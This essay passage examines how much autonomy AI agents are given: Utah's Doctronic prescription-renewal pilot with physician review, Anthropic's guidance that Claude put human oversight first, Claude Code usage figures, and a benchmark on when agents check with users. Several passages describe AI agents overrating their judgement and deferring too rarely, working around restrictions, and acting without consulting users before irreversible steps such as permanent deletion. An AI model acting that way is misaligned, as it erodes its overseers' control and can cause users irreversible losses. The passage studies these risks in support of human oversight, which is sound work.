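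In a Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians are to review its decisions for the first 250 patients before they take effect and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that, in the company's data from before the pilot, the agent's recommendations matched those of doctors in more than 99% of cases.

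The early results showed lower agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in the first five months, the AI agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In every 100 cases, it therefore recommended six or seven renewals that a physician would not have approved. The two agreement rates may not measure quite the same thing, and the sample was small, but the difference is a reason to keep physicians involved until the AI agent has a record in actual use. These physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review.

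Utah's medical licensing board has been more cautious than the officials running the programme. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter of concern, which the Utah Department of Commerce answered in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). Federal law also limits the autonomy Utah can grant. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that the state can waive only its own rules, and asks whether Nolla's system needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration as a medical device.

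### What developers allow

The AI developer Anthropic uses training to influence when its AI agents defer. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), it asks Claude models not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development, and generally to put this above their other aims, including ethics. It does so because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. In the off-switch game, an AI agent defers only while it doubts itself, so one that overrates its judgement will defer too rarely. Anthropic wants Claude to put oversight first even when Claude is confident that it knows better, but whether Claude does so depends on how well the training works.

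After training, an AI agent may still be willing to work around a restriction. Officials in Gailmard's model also overstep their limits, but they weigh the gain against a penalty, and it is unclear what would penalize an AI agent. A developer can instead reduce the agent's reach, in Herrmann and colleagues' sense, for example by cutting off its internet access, which is usually quicker than correcting a bias.

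### What users allow

Users often decide how closely to supervise an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had partly replaced approving steps in advance with watching the agent and interrupting it, much as Utah moves from approving prescriptions to reviewing them afterwards.

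These figures suggest that people grant an AI agent more autonomy as they see it do well. The same pattern could arise, however, if users who distrusted the agent stopped using it, or if users found it tedious to approve every step, however reliable the agent was. Users also learn more from experience about an agent's competence at ordinary tasks than about its rare misbehaviour. A user may see hundreds of correct changes to a program and never encounter a situation in which the agent's aims differ from hers.

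An AI agent's answers about what it would do are not a reliable guide either. *DelegationBench* (2026) examines when AI agents check with the user before acting. For example, a user might ask one to clean up the generated files in a folder. The agent could reasonably move them to the bin, from which the user can restore them for 30 days, but permanent deletion can't be undone. Every model tested stopped to ask less often when it was using tools itself than when it was judging whether a proposed action should go ahead. A user who relied on those judgements would expect the AI agent to consult her more often than it does. Chen and colleagues' tests avoid this problem by having the AI agent carry out the task.

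The consequences depend partly on whether the user can undo what the AI agent has done. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as sending an email or deleting a database, than on drafting the email or flagging a database entry. It also favours delegating tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs. Programmers can usually test a change and reverse it if it fails, so the freedom they give Claude Code is less risky than the same freedom would be with payments or medical records.
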